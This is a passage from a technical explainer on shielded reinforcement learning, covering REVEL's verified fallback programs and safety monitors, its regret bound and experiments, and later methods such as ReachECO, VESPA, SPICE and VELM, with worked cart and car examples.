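Suppose the network has been through the lift and update steps. To the right of the crest, it has learned to hold the cart in place with a = −0.5x, which exactly cancels the roll. To the left, where there is less reward, it returns the cart quickly to the crest with a = −1.5x. The monitor lets the network hold the cart in place only as far as x = 1.75, since a gust could carry the cart past 2 from any point further right. If a gust takes the cart to 1.9, the fallback sends it back to about 0.95 and the cart loses reward.

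### Cutting a region in two

The project step refines the existing program. It uses a heuristic to pick one of the program's regions and cuts it in two with a *cutting plane*, a linear boundary. The boundary is a point when there is one variable and a straight line when there are two, such as the line where speed equals twice the distance.

Each part then gets its own law. The algorithm starts from the old law and adjusts it to imitate the network in that part, while keeping it safe at every step. If the resulting program is closer to the combined policy than the best one so far, the algorithm keeps it. After a fixed number of attempts, it returns the best program it has found. The old program is the first candidate, so it stays in use if no cut improves on it.

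On the ridge, a natural cut is at x = 0, because the network uses k = 0.5 on the right and k = 1.5 on the left. A single law can't copy both, and it can't even come close on the right, because any k below 0.75 is unsafe on the left. For instance, with k = 0.5 at x = −1, the cart would stay where it was and a gust would push it over the edge. With the cut, the 0.75 limit applies only on the left.

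### Proving many laws safe in one calculation

To keep the adjusted law safe, REVEL uses *abstract interpretation*, a technique for checking a program on a whole set of inputs at once. The technique replaces each exact value with a simple shape that contains all the possible values, and carries the shape through the program's calculations. REVEL can use *boxes*, which give every variable an upper and a lower limit. It also represents the numbers in a law as a box, so one calculation can cover a box of states and a box of laws together.

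Take the right side of the ridge, with x from 0 to 2 and k from 0.5 to 1. The next position is (1.5 − k)x + w, which the verifier can bound step by step:

1. 1.5 − k lies between 0.5 and 1.
2. Multiplying by x gives a value between 0 and 2.
3. Adding the wind gives a position between −0.25 and 2.25.

The upper limit is beyond 2, so this calculation does not prove the whole box of laws safe. If k lies between 0.625 and 1 instead, the first step gives 0.5 to 0.875, the second gives 0 to 1.75, and the third gives −0.25 to 2. This final range lies inside the invariant, and the motor command kx never exceeds 2 m. The calculation therefore proves that every law with k between 0.625 and 1 keeps the cart inside the invariant when it starts on the right side, without testing the laws individually.

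The bounds always contain the true values, but they can also contain values that never occur. Suppose the verifier had calculated 1.5x and kx separately, with k from 0.625 to 1. The first lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so their difference would appear to lie between −2 and 3. Wind could then raise the upper bound to 3.25. That bound is correct but far too loose, because it uses x = 2 in the first term and x = 0 in the second. Abstract interpretation can therefore fail to prove that a safe law is safe, but it never approves an unsafe one. To check several steps, the verifier feeds the shape from one step into the next, so the looseness can build up.

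### Gradient steps inside a moving box

The imitation routine repeats the following steps for each part of the cut region:

1. It draws a box around the law's current numbers, wide enough to contain every law that the next gradient step could lead to.
2. It searches the box for an unsafe law. If it finds one, it trims the box to leave that law out, and it continues until abstract interpretation proves the whole box safe.
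3. It takes a gradient step that brings the law closer to the network's actions.
4. If the step ends outside the box, it moves the law to the nearest point inside.

For the right side of the ridge, k starts at 1 and the network's value is 0.5. Suppose a gradient step can change k by at most 0.2 and trimming removes exactly the unsafe values.

| Step | k before | Box drawn | Box after trimming | Gradient step leads to | k after |
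|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.625 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.425 to 0.825 | 0.625 to 0.825 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

The first trim removes laws that would shut down the motor at x = 2. The others remove laws too weak to keep the cart inside the invariant. In step 1, the gradient step stays inside the box, so the box doesn't affect the law. In step 2, the routine has to move the law back from 0.6 to 0.625, and from then on the law is as close to the network as the current invariant allows.

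On the left side, k rises from 1 to 1.2, 1.4 and then 1.5, which is the network's value. No trimming is needed because every law in these boxes keeps the cart on the ridge.

### The wider region

The new fallback is a = −1.5x on the left and a = −0.625x on the right. So far, the proof covers only the old invariant, from −1 to 2. Anderson and colleagues explain in their reply to the reviewers that REVEL then enlarges the monitor's region until the verifier can no longer prove it safe.

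The cart's invariant can't extend further left because of the drop at −1. On the right, the new law is gentler than the old one, so it reaches the motor's limit further out, at x = 3.2. From there, the worst gust leaves the cart at 3.05, so the interval from −1 to 3.2 is a valid invariant. The middle row of the table shows the most a single law could have achieved, with k at its lowest safe value of 0.75.

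| Fallback | Invariant | Actions the monitor allows at x = 1.5 | Furthest point where the network can hold the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, a = −x | −1 to 2 | −2 to −0.5 | 1.75 |
| One new law, a = −0.75x | −1 to 2.67 | −2 to 0.17 | 2.42 |
| Two laws, cut at x = 0 | −1 to 3.2 | −2 to 0.7 | 2.95 |

With the original fallback, a network at x = 1.5 always had to push the cart back towards the crest. With the updated one, it can let the cart roll outwards, or push it outwards a little, and collect the higher reward near 3 m. Interventions also send the cart back less far, because the new fallback imitates the network's behaviour. At x = 1.9, the old fallback sent the cart back to about 0.95, and the new one sends it back to about 1.66.

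In a second round, the larger invariant allows k on the right to fall to about 0.58, which extends the invariant to about 3.46. No controller could extend it beyond 3.5, because from there even the motor's full push of 2 m can't overcome the roll and the worst gust. The worst-case model of the ridge stays the same throughout, so the region grows only because the fallback improves.

### Why verifying a thin strip is enough

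In the cart example, the safe values of k form an interval that is easy to calculate in advance. A realistic program has many more parameters. With four state variables and one action, each law has five, so a program with ten branches has 50. The safe programs then form a region in a 50-dimensional space, and its boundary can be very complicated. Anderson explains that computing the whole region is intractable and that a single verified box covers only a small part of it.

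The imitation routine only has to verify programs within one gradient step of the current one. It draws a new box around the current law at each step, so the verifier checks only a thin strip of the program space along the law's path. On the ridge, a single box around the original law would have stopped k at 0.8, giving an invariant that ends at 2.5 m. Redrawing the box let k reach 0.625.

If the verified box is at least as large as the gradient step, the safety requirement doesn't slow imitation at that step. It matters only where the path reaches the edge of the safe region, or where the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove that a safe law is safe.

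The strip also limits the search. Every program along the path is safe, so for a given cut, the routine can reach only programs connected to the old fallback by a chain of safe ones. It can't reach a better program on the far side of an unsafe region unless a later cut opens another route.

### Replacing the fallback during training

When a new fallback takes over, the system must already be inside the new invariant. REVEL ensures this by making each new fallback safe in at least the states the old one covered.

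Later methods need a similar rule. In Feng and colleagues' train example, new measurements can enlarge the region the shield treats as safe but never shrink it. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a shield that the learner recomputes from data, replacing the current safe region only if the new one passes a certification test.

In REVEL's experiments, Anderson and colleagues proved that, from any state in φ, the combined policy can't violate the safety rule within a fixed number of steps T. Training episodes lasted at most 100 or 200 steps, depending on the task, so the proof covers a whole episode if T is at least as long as the episode. It would not cover a machine that runs indefinitely, which needs a true invariant like the one for the cart.

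### What the designer still has to supply

REVEL needs a safe fallback before training begins. In the experiments, Anderson and colleagues wrote trivial fallback programs by hand. In one task, a robot has to reach a goal without entering a forbidden area, and the first fallback never moves the robot. This program never reaches the goal, but it is easy to prove safe and gives the first network a starting point. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the methods of Fulton and Platzer or Zhu and colleagues could produce the first fallback automatically, but they did not try this.

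The designer also has to write the worst-case model. Several reviewers doubted that this was realistic, and one asked what to do in a completely unknown environment. Anderson and colleagues answered that any proof about future states needs such a model, but that it only needs to describe the limits of what can happen. Their cruise control model, for example, assumes limits on how hard the cars can brake and accelerate, but doesn't predict what the other driver will do.

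More recent systems learn the model too. Wang and Zhu's *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* describes VELM, which learns formulas for how the environment behaves, computes which states are reachable under those formulas, and confines the learner to the states it has verified as safe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates the environment's probabilities from experience and, by default, recomputes its shield every 1,000 episodes. Both shields can improve because their models do, whereas REVEL's model stays fixed. But their safety checks apply to the learned model, and the real environment may behave in ways the model does not predict.

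## What REVEL's theory and experiments show

REVEL's safety proof holds however badly the network learns, so it doesn't establish how well the resulting controller performs. Anderson and colleagues address performance with a theorem about the quality of the fallbacks and experiments on ten simulated control tasks.

### The regret bound

The theorem concerns g₁ to g_T, the fallbacks that REVEL produces in T rounds. J(g) is the expected total cost when program g acts alone, and lower is better. The *regret* is the gap between the average cost of these programs and the cost of g*, the best program of the same kind:

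E[(J(g₁) + … + J(g_T)) / T] − J(g*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β + L·ζ)

E is the average over the randomness in training, and O means the regret is at most a constant times the expression in brackets.

| Symbol | Meaning | What would make it smaller |
|---|---|---|
| T | Number of rounds | (More rounds make 1/T smaller) |
| σ | Size of the random error in the estimated gradient | More data for each estimate |
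| ε | How far the project step can land from the closest safe program | A more thorough search |
| β | Systematic error in the gradient from sampling | Better estimation |
| L | How sharply the gradient of the cost can change between policies | Nothing, as it belongs to the task |
| ζ | Upper limit on the probability that the fallback acts | Fewer interventions |

Longer training shrinks only the 1/T term. The experiments used T = 5, so √(1/T) was about 0.45. After 500 rounds it would be 0.045, but if ε were 0.01, √(1/T + ε) would still be above 0.1. The last two terms of the bound don't depend on T. If the fallback acts in a tenth of the steps, L·ζ is 0.1·L after any number of rounds.

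The ζ term comes from the policy update. Training combines contributions from individual time steps to estimate how a change in the policy would change the cost, and the steps on which the fallback acts contribute nothing. If no contribution can be larger than m, leaving out a fraction ζ of the steps changes the estimate by at most m·ζ. The published proof instead bounds part of the error by a constant unrelated to ζ, then drops that constant from the result. The argument above closes this gap, since its premise that the contributions have a maximum size is also a claim in the published proof.

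The theorem takes ζ as given and doesn't show that it falls during training, although a larger invariant should lower it.

### Assumptions that real tasks break

Anderson and colleagues describe their assumptions as simplifying. One is that the combined policies form a *vector space*, meaning that adding two of them, or multiplying one by any number, gives another policy of the same kind. The proof assumes the same of the verified programs, but this fails for the cart on the ridge. The law a = −x keeps the cart safe, but multiplying it by zero gives a = 0, which lets the cart roll off the edge.

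The theorem also requires a limit on how far apart two policies can be. A vector space with more than one policy has no such limit, because multiplying a policy by ever larger numbers moves it ever further away. Taken literally, the assumptions therefore contradict each other. Mathematicians usually avoid this problem by working in a limited region that contains the average of any two of its members, but safe programs often don't form such a region either. In one of the ten tasks, a robot must get around an obstacle between it and the goal, and it can pass on either side. Averaging the actions of a program that goes up first and one that goes right first can steer the robot diagonally into the obstacle.

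Another assumption is that the cost is *convex*, so that the average of two policies never costs more than the average of their costs. The mountain-car task, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out, violates this assumption. Two good policies can differ only in which way they push a car standing at the bottom. Their average doesn't push it at all, so the car never leaves.

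Even where the assumptions roughly hold, the theorem applies only to the programs. REVEL returns the combined policy, in which the network chooses most actions if interventions are rare. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a shielded network was faster than its fallback program alone, a kind of benefit the theorem doesn't measure. The theorem is best read as a list of factors that can limit REVEL's performance, including frequent interventions. REVEL's safety doesn't depend on the theorem.

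### Ten control tasks

Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with three alternatives. Two were the unshielded methods from the first section, DDPG and constrained policy optimization (CPO). CPO tries to keep the average number of violations below a chosen tolerance. They lowered this tolerance from 25 to 1, which still allowed some violations. The third alternative was REVEL with a static shield, which kept the initial hand-written fallback throughout training.

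Most training runs lasted 100,000 steps, but those on the obstacle tasks lasted 400,000. The violation figures in the table are averages over five runs. The last two columns give REVEL's training time.

| Task | Safety rule | Violations, DDPG | Violations, CPO | Network updates | Fallback updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain-car | Don't go over the left hill | 0 | 3.6 | 32 min | 89 min |
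| Road | Speed limit | 0 | 0 | 16 min | 157 min |
| Road, two dimensions | Speed limit | 113 | 71 | 17 min | 325 min |
| Noisy road | Speed limit | 1,130 | 8,526 | 16 min | 213 min |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | Speed limit | 107 | 0 | 16 min | 425 min |
| Obstacle beside the route | Avoid it | 12 | 1 | 72 min | 464 min |
| Obstacle on the route | Avoid it | 96 | 119 | 73 min | 361 min |
| Pendulum | Limit on swing speed | 92 | 9,906 | 22 min | 2 min |
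| Cruise control | Don't hit the car ahead | 4 | 673 | 18 min | 1 min |
| Car racing | Avoid the obstacle while circling it | 4,956 | 22 | 73 min | 265 min |

On the pendulum, CPO had about one violation per ten training steps. The proof implies that REVEL had none on any task, provided each simulator stays within its worst-case model. One NeurIPS reviewer asked Anderson and colleagues to report REVEL's violations as well, but the published table covers only the other two methods.

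REVEL's safety came with little loss of performance on most tasks. Its final cost was similar to or lower than DDPG's on seven tasks and slightly higher on two. Anderson and colleagues don't comment on the remaining task. Compared with CPO, REVEL did better on four tasks and slightly worse on two.

### Static and updated fallbacks

REVEL beat the static shield on four of the ten tasks, by a wide margin on mountain-car and the noisy road. The trained controllers' paths show why. With an obstacle on the route, the statically shielded robot turns sharply where the fallback has to take over, while REVEL's robot curves smoothly around the obstacle. In cruise control, the statically shielded car slows down first. REVEL's car closes the gap faster and brakes later without crashing, while the cars trained with DDPG and CPO crash.

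Each static shield used the same trivial fallback that REVEL started from. The experiment therefore shows that updating a poor fallback can help a lot, but not how REVEL would compare with a carefully designed static shield. On the other six tasks, Anderson and colleagues claim no advantage for REVEL even over these trivial static shields.

One reviewer objected that the static shield completely outperformed REVEL on mountain-car, but the published paper lists that task as one of REVEL's two clearest wins. The reviewer may have misread the plots, which show cost, so lower curves are better. The results may also have changed between the submission and the final version.

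Anderson and colleagues report that updating the fallback took 87% of the training time on average, excluding the pendulum and cruise control tasks, whose simple safety rules made it quick. The unweighted average over all ten tasks is 71%. Dividing the total update time for all ten by their total training time also gives 87%, because the slow tasks then count for more.

Training with a static shield would skip these updates. If the rest of that training takes about as long as REVEL's network updates, REVEL took nearly four times as long as a static shield would on mountain-car and 14 times as long on the noisy road. An engineer who trains a controller once and uses it for years might accept the extra time, but it has no benefit on a task where the two shields perform equally well.

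### What the reviewers wanted to know

Computing time was also the reviewers' main concern. One pointed out that the submission gave no evidence for its claim to be computationally practical, and the published version includes the times in the table above. After the authors replied, the same reviewer still wanted a direct comparison with the time a static shield takes, but the paper doesn't include one. The area chair called the slow updates a major drawback, but considered them separate from the method's merits and recommended a borderline acceptance.

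Another reviewer asked how often the network, rather than the fallback, chooses the action. The published paper doesn't report this frequency, which would have shown whether the region open to the network grows during training. It would also have given a value for ζ, the only term in the regret bound that a reader could easily measure.

A third reviewer doubted that piecewise linear programs would work with many state variables, since the number of regions could become very large. There is a hint of this problem in the table, where going from one dimension to two roughly doubled the time for fallback updates on both the plain and the noisy road but hardly changed the time for network updates. Two comparisons aren't enough to predict what would happen with ten or twenty variables.

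The fourth question was whether an ordinary algorithm with a large enough penalty for unsafe states would do as well as REVEL. DDPG had a penalty for unsafe states and still violated the safety constraints on eight tasks, although a larger penalty or a planning algorithm might have done better.

Anderson and colleagues warn about the risk of a wrong specification, but their experiments can't measure that risk because they derived each worst-case model from the physics of the simulator it had to cover.

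### Verifying the network itself

The case for a separate program depends on the tools of 2020 failing to verify REVEL's networks within a half-hour limit. REVEL's own fallback updates, which include searching for a better program as well as proving it safe, also averaged more than half an hour on seven of the ten tasks. However, REVEL needs only five updates per run.

Verification tools have improved since, but they still work on small problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of four tools on 12 systems with neural controllers. One controller, for cruise control, is a network with five layers of 20 neurons. The tools have to show that the car keeps its distance for five seconds after the car ahead slows down, with both cars starting in narrow ranges of position and speed. Another network steers a vehicle for ten seconds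 from starting positions that vary by only 0.05 in each direction. Sasaki and colleagues say that existing methods can't yet handle the very large networks used in many real applications, and that checking a network together with the system it controls remains a key challenge.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) measured how long it takes to repair and verify a neural network controller in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. For a cruise control task with two state variables, they used a verifier to find states in which a standard network with four layers of 64 neurons acted unsafely, retrained the network on those states, and repeated the process until the verifier accepted it. This took 1,760 seconds (about 29 minutes) on average. The verifier had the exact safe region in advance, so it only had to prove that the network never chose an action that would leave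 the region and, in effect, that a shield would never have to intervene.

The same loop took 25 seconds for a controller built from small lookup tables. Such a controller divides the states into a grid and has one fixed action for each cell, so the verifier can look up the action instead of working out what a network might do across a range of inputs.

Verifying a network is now feasible on an easy task, but it takes about as long as the 2020 attempts ran before timing out, which is far too slow to repeat thousands of times during training. None of these papers reran the networks from REVEL's experiments, so nobody knows how today's tools would do on them.

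### Repairing individual actions

A verifier that finds a dangerous state has not yet found the mistake, because the action to change may have come much earlier. Kresse and colleagues' own method, ReachECO, searches backwards for that action in a lookup-table controller:

1. It computes which states the controller can reach, one step at a time, until some action could lead to an unsafe state.
2. It looks for a different action at that point that keeps the system safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and searches for a safe sequence from there, and so on.
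3. When it has found safe alternatives for every failure, a solver picks one action for each affected cell, staying close to the original controller where it can.
4. It changes those cells, leaves all the others alone and resumes the verification.

Kresse and colleagues prove that this process always ends, either with a verified controller or with a report that it found no repair.

On the cruise control task, five lookup-table controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of 1,000 test runs before repair. ReachECO repaired and verified each one in about 2 seconds given the exact safe region, and in about 19 seconds given only the definition of a crash. With the safe region, it changed the controller's output in 8% of states, while retraining changed it in 97%. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because crashes carry a large penalty.

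A simulated spacecraft docking task with four state variables was harder because the verifier had to track the spacecraft for more than 850 steps. ReachECO verified all three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes. The worst controller needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. In a third task, a car had no collisions in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier could not rule one out at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds. Some of these cells lie where the car almost never goes, so the repair may have prevented rare accidents or only satisfied an overly conservative verifier.

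Kresse and colleagues compare the resulting controller to a "sparse, statically compiled shield". Its corrections are built in, so it needs neither a monitor nor a separate fallback when it runs. They name scaling to systems with more variables as the most important remaining challenge.

### VESPA: retraining where the proof fails

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) repairs decision trees, which choose an action through a series of tests such as "is the speed below 2?". A tree takes one fixed action in each box of states, so a verifier can follow boxes of reachable states through it. When a box fails verification, VESPA traces it back to the earlier states it came from. It then continues training the tree, starting half of the episodes from those states, and verifies the new tree.

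König and colleagues tested this on two standard tasks, each with a limit of 200 steps. The first is another version of mountain-car, where "safe" means that the car provably reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps from every starting position. None of the original trees met this requirement, and on average the verifier could prove it for only 56% of the starting positions. After at most five rounds, VESPA had produced a fully proved tree in 53 of 60 runs. The same loop without the traced-back states succeeded in 46, so most of the benefit came from repeated training and checking, with a smaller part from the failures supplied by the verifier. The average reward rose from 84 to 92.

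The second task, CartPole, is closer to ordinary safety, since a cart has to keep a pole upright and stay on its track. The original trees were provably safe for 64 steps on average, and VESPA raised this to at least 93. No run reached 200 steps, and in 40 of 48 runs the verifier ran out of memory first. The repaired trees also did worse at the task, with the average reward falling from 496 to 423 out of 500. König and colleagues suggest the reward fell because retraining stopped each episode at step 200, while the score counts 500 steps.

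They also show why engineers can't rely on testing alone. One tree they checked had a nearly perfect score, but it failed within 200 steps from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including one of those failures.

### What repair leaves to the fallback

These methods weaken the case for deploying a separate fallback on systems with two to four variables, because engineers who can prove the learned controller safe don't need a monitor or the computation it requires. But the fastest verification results come from lookup tables and decision trees, which are easy to verify for much the same reason as REVEL's piecewise linear programs. Ordinary neural networks are still slow to verify, and REVEL can use one without verifying it.

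A faster verifier would not be enough to make training safe. A typical VESPA check took 23 seconds on mountain-car and 180 seconds on CartPole, so a thousand checks would take about 6 and 50 hours, respectively. More importantly, an unfinished policy usually fails the check. Without a fallback, the only safe response is to keep the policy from acting, and then it can't collect the experience it needs to improve. With a fallback, the policy can act whenever the monitor accepts the action it proposes. König and colleagues and Kresse and colleagues both start from trained controllers that fail verification and improve them in simulation, where a crash does no damage. VESPA starts half of its training episodes from states that led to failure.

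## SPICE: computing the shield from a learned model

REVEL needs a hand-written worst-case model. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022), a later paper by three of REVEL's four authors, removes this requirement. It presents SPICE, which learns a model from the agent's own experience and computes a shield from it.

### Training without a worst-case model

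SPICE starts with a random network and no data, and repeats four steps:

1. The network acts in the real environment for ten episodes, and SPICE records every state, action and next state.
2. SPICE fits a model M to all the data collected so far.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the network inside M, using 70 simulated episodes.
4. The loop returns to step 1, where a shield computed from M now checks every action.

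In the first iteration, SPICE has no model and therefore no shield, so the random network acts without restriction. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that SPICE gives no guarantees about this first policy. They suggest starting with a cautious model and refining it through learning, although someone would have to write that initial model.

SPICE's guarantee for the later policies is also weaker than REVEL's. SPICE aims only to keep the probability of a violation below a chosen limit δ, because a finite amount of data can't rule out new behavior from the environment.

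With a learned model, an accident can happen because the model is wrong or because the policy takes an action that the model would predict to be dangerous. SPICE tries to eliminate the second cause.

### Weakest preconditions

SPICE uses the *weakest precondition*, an idea that Edsger Dijkstra developed for proving programs correct. Suppose a program adds 1 to its input x, and the output has to be greater than 0. Requiring x > 5 would guarantee this but rule out many inputs that work. Requiring x > −1 also guarantees it and rules out none of them, so x > −1 is the weakest precondition.

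In SPICE, the program is the model of the environment. Its inputs are a state and an action, and its output is the next state, which may be any member of a set f(x, u). A formula ψ is the weakest precondition of a safety condition φ if:

- whenever ψ is true before the step, φ is true afterwards, whichever state in f(x, u) follows
- every other formula with this property implies ψ

The first part makes the shield safe, and the second makes it as permissive as the model allows. The switching rule in the first section already uses a weakest precondition, since P#(s, a) ⊆ φ is that of φ for one step. SPICE works backwards through several steps to check whether some sequence of actions avoids the unsafe set throughout. It therefore needs no invariant, and no fallback program to preserve one.

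### From a proposed action to a safe one

Working backwards through a complicated model is too slow to do at every step. SPICE therefore replaces M with a linear approximation around the current state and the proposed action:

f(x, u) = Ax + Bu + c + Δ

A and B are matrices, c is a vector, and each element of Δ is an unknown number between −ε and ε. For f to contain the real next state, ε has to cover both the curvature that the approximation ignores and the error in M.

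SPICE then writes down the safety condition for each of the next H steps, where H is the *horizon*. Working backward from the last step, it substitutes the formula for f, using the most harmful value of Δ each time. This gives linear inequalities that contain only the known current state and the next H actions.

The paper's example is a car with a speed limit of 1. An action a is an acceleration that changes the speed by 0.1a per step, plus noise of up to 0.01 either way. The car is travelling at 0.9 and the horizon is two steps, so the safety condition is v₁ ≤ 1 and v₂ ≤ 1.

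| Stage | Condition for the first step | Condition for the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | v₁ ≤ 1 | v₂ ≤ 1 |
| Replace v₂ | v₁ ≤ 1 | v₁ + 0.1a₁ + 0.01 ≤ 1 |
| Replace v₁ | v₀ + 0.1a₀ + 0.01 ≤ 1 | v₀ + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.02 ≤ 1 |
| Insert v₀ = 0.9 | a₀ ≤ 0.9 | a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8 |

If the network proposes an acceleration of 1, it breaks the first-step condition. SPICE looks for the closest action that satisfies both conditions by solving:

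minimize (a₀ − 1)² subject to a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8

This is a *quadratic program*, which minimizes a squared quantity under linear constraints, and standard solvers handle it quickly. The answer is a₀ = 0.9, with a₁ at −0.1 or below. Even if the noise adds 0.01 at both steps, the speed reaches exactly 1 after the first step and does not rise after the second. Anderson and colleagues give the answer as 0.8, which would be correct if the car could not brake at the second step.

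Only the first action counts towards the distance, because SPICE executes only that one. The later actions just have to exist. At the next step the shield repeats the computation with the new speed and the network's new proposal.

### Safe regions made of several pieces

The speed limit is a single linear inequality, but the method handles any convex polyhedron, meaning any region where a set of linear inequalities all hold. The space around an obstacle doesn't have this form. For example, a rectangular obstacle on a plane leaves four overlapping safe regions, one on each side.

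The robot could be in any of the four regions at each step, so a five-step plan would have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations to check. SPICE considers only plans that stay in the same region for the whole horizon. It solves one quadratic program per region, four in this case, and picks the result closest to the proposed action. Any plan it accepts is safe under the model, but it rejects some safe plans.

The paper illustrates this with a robot that is safe if x ≥ 2 or y ≤ 1. The robot controls its acceleration, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. Suppose it is at x = 1.88 and y = 0.82, moving at speed 1 in both directions, and the network proposes to keep going:

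| | x | y | Safe because |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.88 | 0.82 | y ≤ 1 |
| After one step | 1.98 | 0.92 | y ≤ 1 |
| After two steps | 2.08 | 1.02 | x ≥ 2 |

The robot passes the corner safely, but neither condition is true after both steps. A two-step shield would therefore make it accelerate downwards at 2 or more to keep y at 1 or below.

The robot can still get round the corner if it first reaches the overlap, where x ≥ 2 and y ≤ 1. From there, it can plan a path that stays in the other region, so it mostly loses only speed. If two regions share only an edge, the designer can add a third that overlaps both. If they touch only at a point, the slightest error would take the robot into the unsafe set, so no shield could verify the crossing.

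### What the safety theorem assumes

The theorem states that after i steps, for any i within the horizon, the system is safe with probability at least (1 − δ_M)^i. It has three assumptions:

- In every state and for every action, the real next state is within ε of the model's prediction, except with probability δ_M.
- The linear approximation contains the model's prediction everywhere that the system could reach within the horizon.
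- The starting state has *realizable safety*, meaning that some sequence of actions keeps the shield's problem solvable at every step.

If the allowed probability of failure is 1% over five steps, δ_M can be at most about 0.2%. Anderson and colleagues print a different formula, δ_M < 1 − (1 − δ)/exp(H − 1), which can't be right because, with the same numbers, it would accept a model whose error exceeds ε in 98% of its predictions.

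The third assumption appears only in the appendix and is too weak for the proof. Even if a safe sequence exists at the start, the shield can leave it to stay close to the network's proposals.

Suppose the car from the first section, with brakes of 5 m/s² and a new action every half second, is 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s. It needs 40 m to stop, so full braking would prevent a crash. The network proposes to coast, and the horizon is five steps. After half a second of coasting and two seconds of full braking, the car would still be 5 m from the wall, so the shield allows it to coast. The car is then 35 m from the wall and still needs 40 m to stop, so it can no longer avoid the wall. A five-step plan still exists at this point, because full braking covers only 34.4 m in that time, but one step later there is none.

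With a horizon of seven steps, the shield would not have let the car coast. An inductive invariant rules out this problem for any number of steps.

### When no safe sequence exists

If no sequence of actions satisfies the inequalities, the quadratic program has no solution. SPICE then switches to a backup controller, which the paper describes as simplistic and which can't always keep the system safe. This controller is SPICE's only fallback in the usual sense, and it is unverified.

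A short horizon can cause this, as with the car, but so can a long one. For the cart on the ridge in the section on REVEL, a sequence of actions fixed in advance can't correct for the gusts, so the effect of each gust, up to 0.25 m, grows by half at every later step. The cart could be up to 2.0 m either side of its predicted position after four steps, and 3.3 m after five. The safe part of the ridge is 5 m wide, so with a horizon of five SPICE would find no safe sequence from any starting point, even though the law a = −x keeps the cart safe forever.

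Something similar happened in the experiments. On most tasks, a horizon of one step gave poor safety. On the task with an obstacle beside the route, violations fell as the horizon grew, but on cruise control, mountain-car and the two-dimensional noisy road, very long horizons increased them. Anderson and colleagues attribute the increase to accumulated model error, which more often leaves the program without a solution. They chose a horizon of five steps for every task.

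### Ten tasks, with violations

The researchers tested SPICE on the ten tasks from REVEL's experiments, with nine training runs per task and a limit of 48 hours per run. One baseline was CPO, the constrained learning algorithm that REVEL was also compared with. The other used a *safety critic* as the shield. This is a neural network trained to predict whether an action will eventually lead to an accident, and the policy keeps proposing actions until the critic accepts one. The original code was not available, so the researchers replaced SPICE's shield with their own implementation of the critic.

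| Task | CPO | Safety critic | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain-car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road, two dimensions | 103 | 64 | 41 |
| Noisy road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Obstacle beside the route | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle on the route | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
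| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |

The table counts safety violations during training. Anderson and colleagues report that SPICE reduced them by an average of 89% against CPO and 73% against the safety critic. These averages are geometric means of the ratios on individual tasks, and two tasks, mountain-car and the obstacle beside the route, dominate them. With those two excluded, the safety critic had about 9% more violations than SPICE on the same measure. The safety critic had fewer violations than SPICE on three tasks.

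They give two possible reasons for those three results. A linear approximation can be inaccurate, and SPICE looks only five steps ahead, while the safety critic tries to predict accidents any number of steps ahead.

SPICE's violation totals are also far above the zero that REVEL's proof implies on the same tasks. On several tasks, the lack of a worst-case model led to more than a thousand violations, so a designer who can write such a model gets much more safety from it.

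The paper shows returns only as curves. It reports that SPICE came close to CPO on most tasks and performed about as well as the safety critic. It does not include an unshielded learner, so the comparison doesn't show how much the shield lowers returns.

A second theorem limits how far the shielded policies can fall short of the best safe policy on average. It adds two terms to REVEL's regret bound, for the differences between the model and the real environment and between the policy that gathered the data and the policy in training. It keeps REVEL's contradictory assumption that the policies form a vector space of limited size. It also assumes that a policy gives each action either zero probability or at least some fixed minimum, but soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm used in the experiments, normally draws its actions from a bell-shaped distribution, whose tails become arbitrarily thin.

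### VELM: a formula for the model and a law for each step

SPICE's plans can't react to disturbances, which limits how far ahead it can look. Wang and Zhu's system, VELM, avoids this by returning to a verified fallback program. It follows the same outer loop as SPICE, including an unprotected first policy, but learns a different kind of model.

VELM uses *symbolic regression*, which searches for a mathematical expression that fits the data. The expressions can contain state variables, constants, the four arithmetic operations, sines and cosines. For a cart balancing a pole, VELM found that the position changes by 0.02 times the speed at each step. Its formulas for the changes in speed are longer and contain sines. VELM uses the largest prediction error in its data as the bound ε, and learns a new formula only when an observation falls outside the predicted range.

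The fallback has a separate linear law for each time step of the task. The tool Flow* uses the learned formula to compute the reachable sets S₀, S₁, … up to the end of the task, allowing for any error up to ε. VELM adjusts the laws to imitate the network while reducing the overlap between the reachable sets and the unsafe set. It stops when the overlap is zero and the imitation no longer improves.

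At run time, the shield accepts the network's action if every predicted next state lies in one of these sets, for the next step or an earlier one. Otherwise it applies the law for a set that contains the current state. For example, if the system is in S₃, the law for step 3 takes it to S₄, which the tool has already checked.

On the ridge, a control law such as a = −x also corrects for earlier gusts, so the cart stays within 0.5 m of the crest no matter how long the task lasts.

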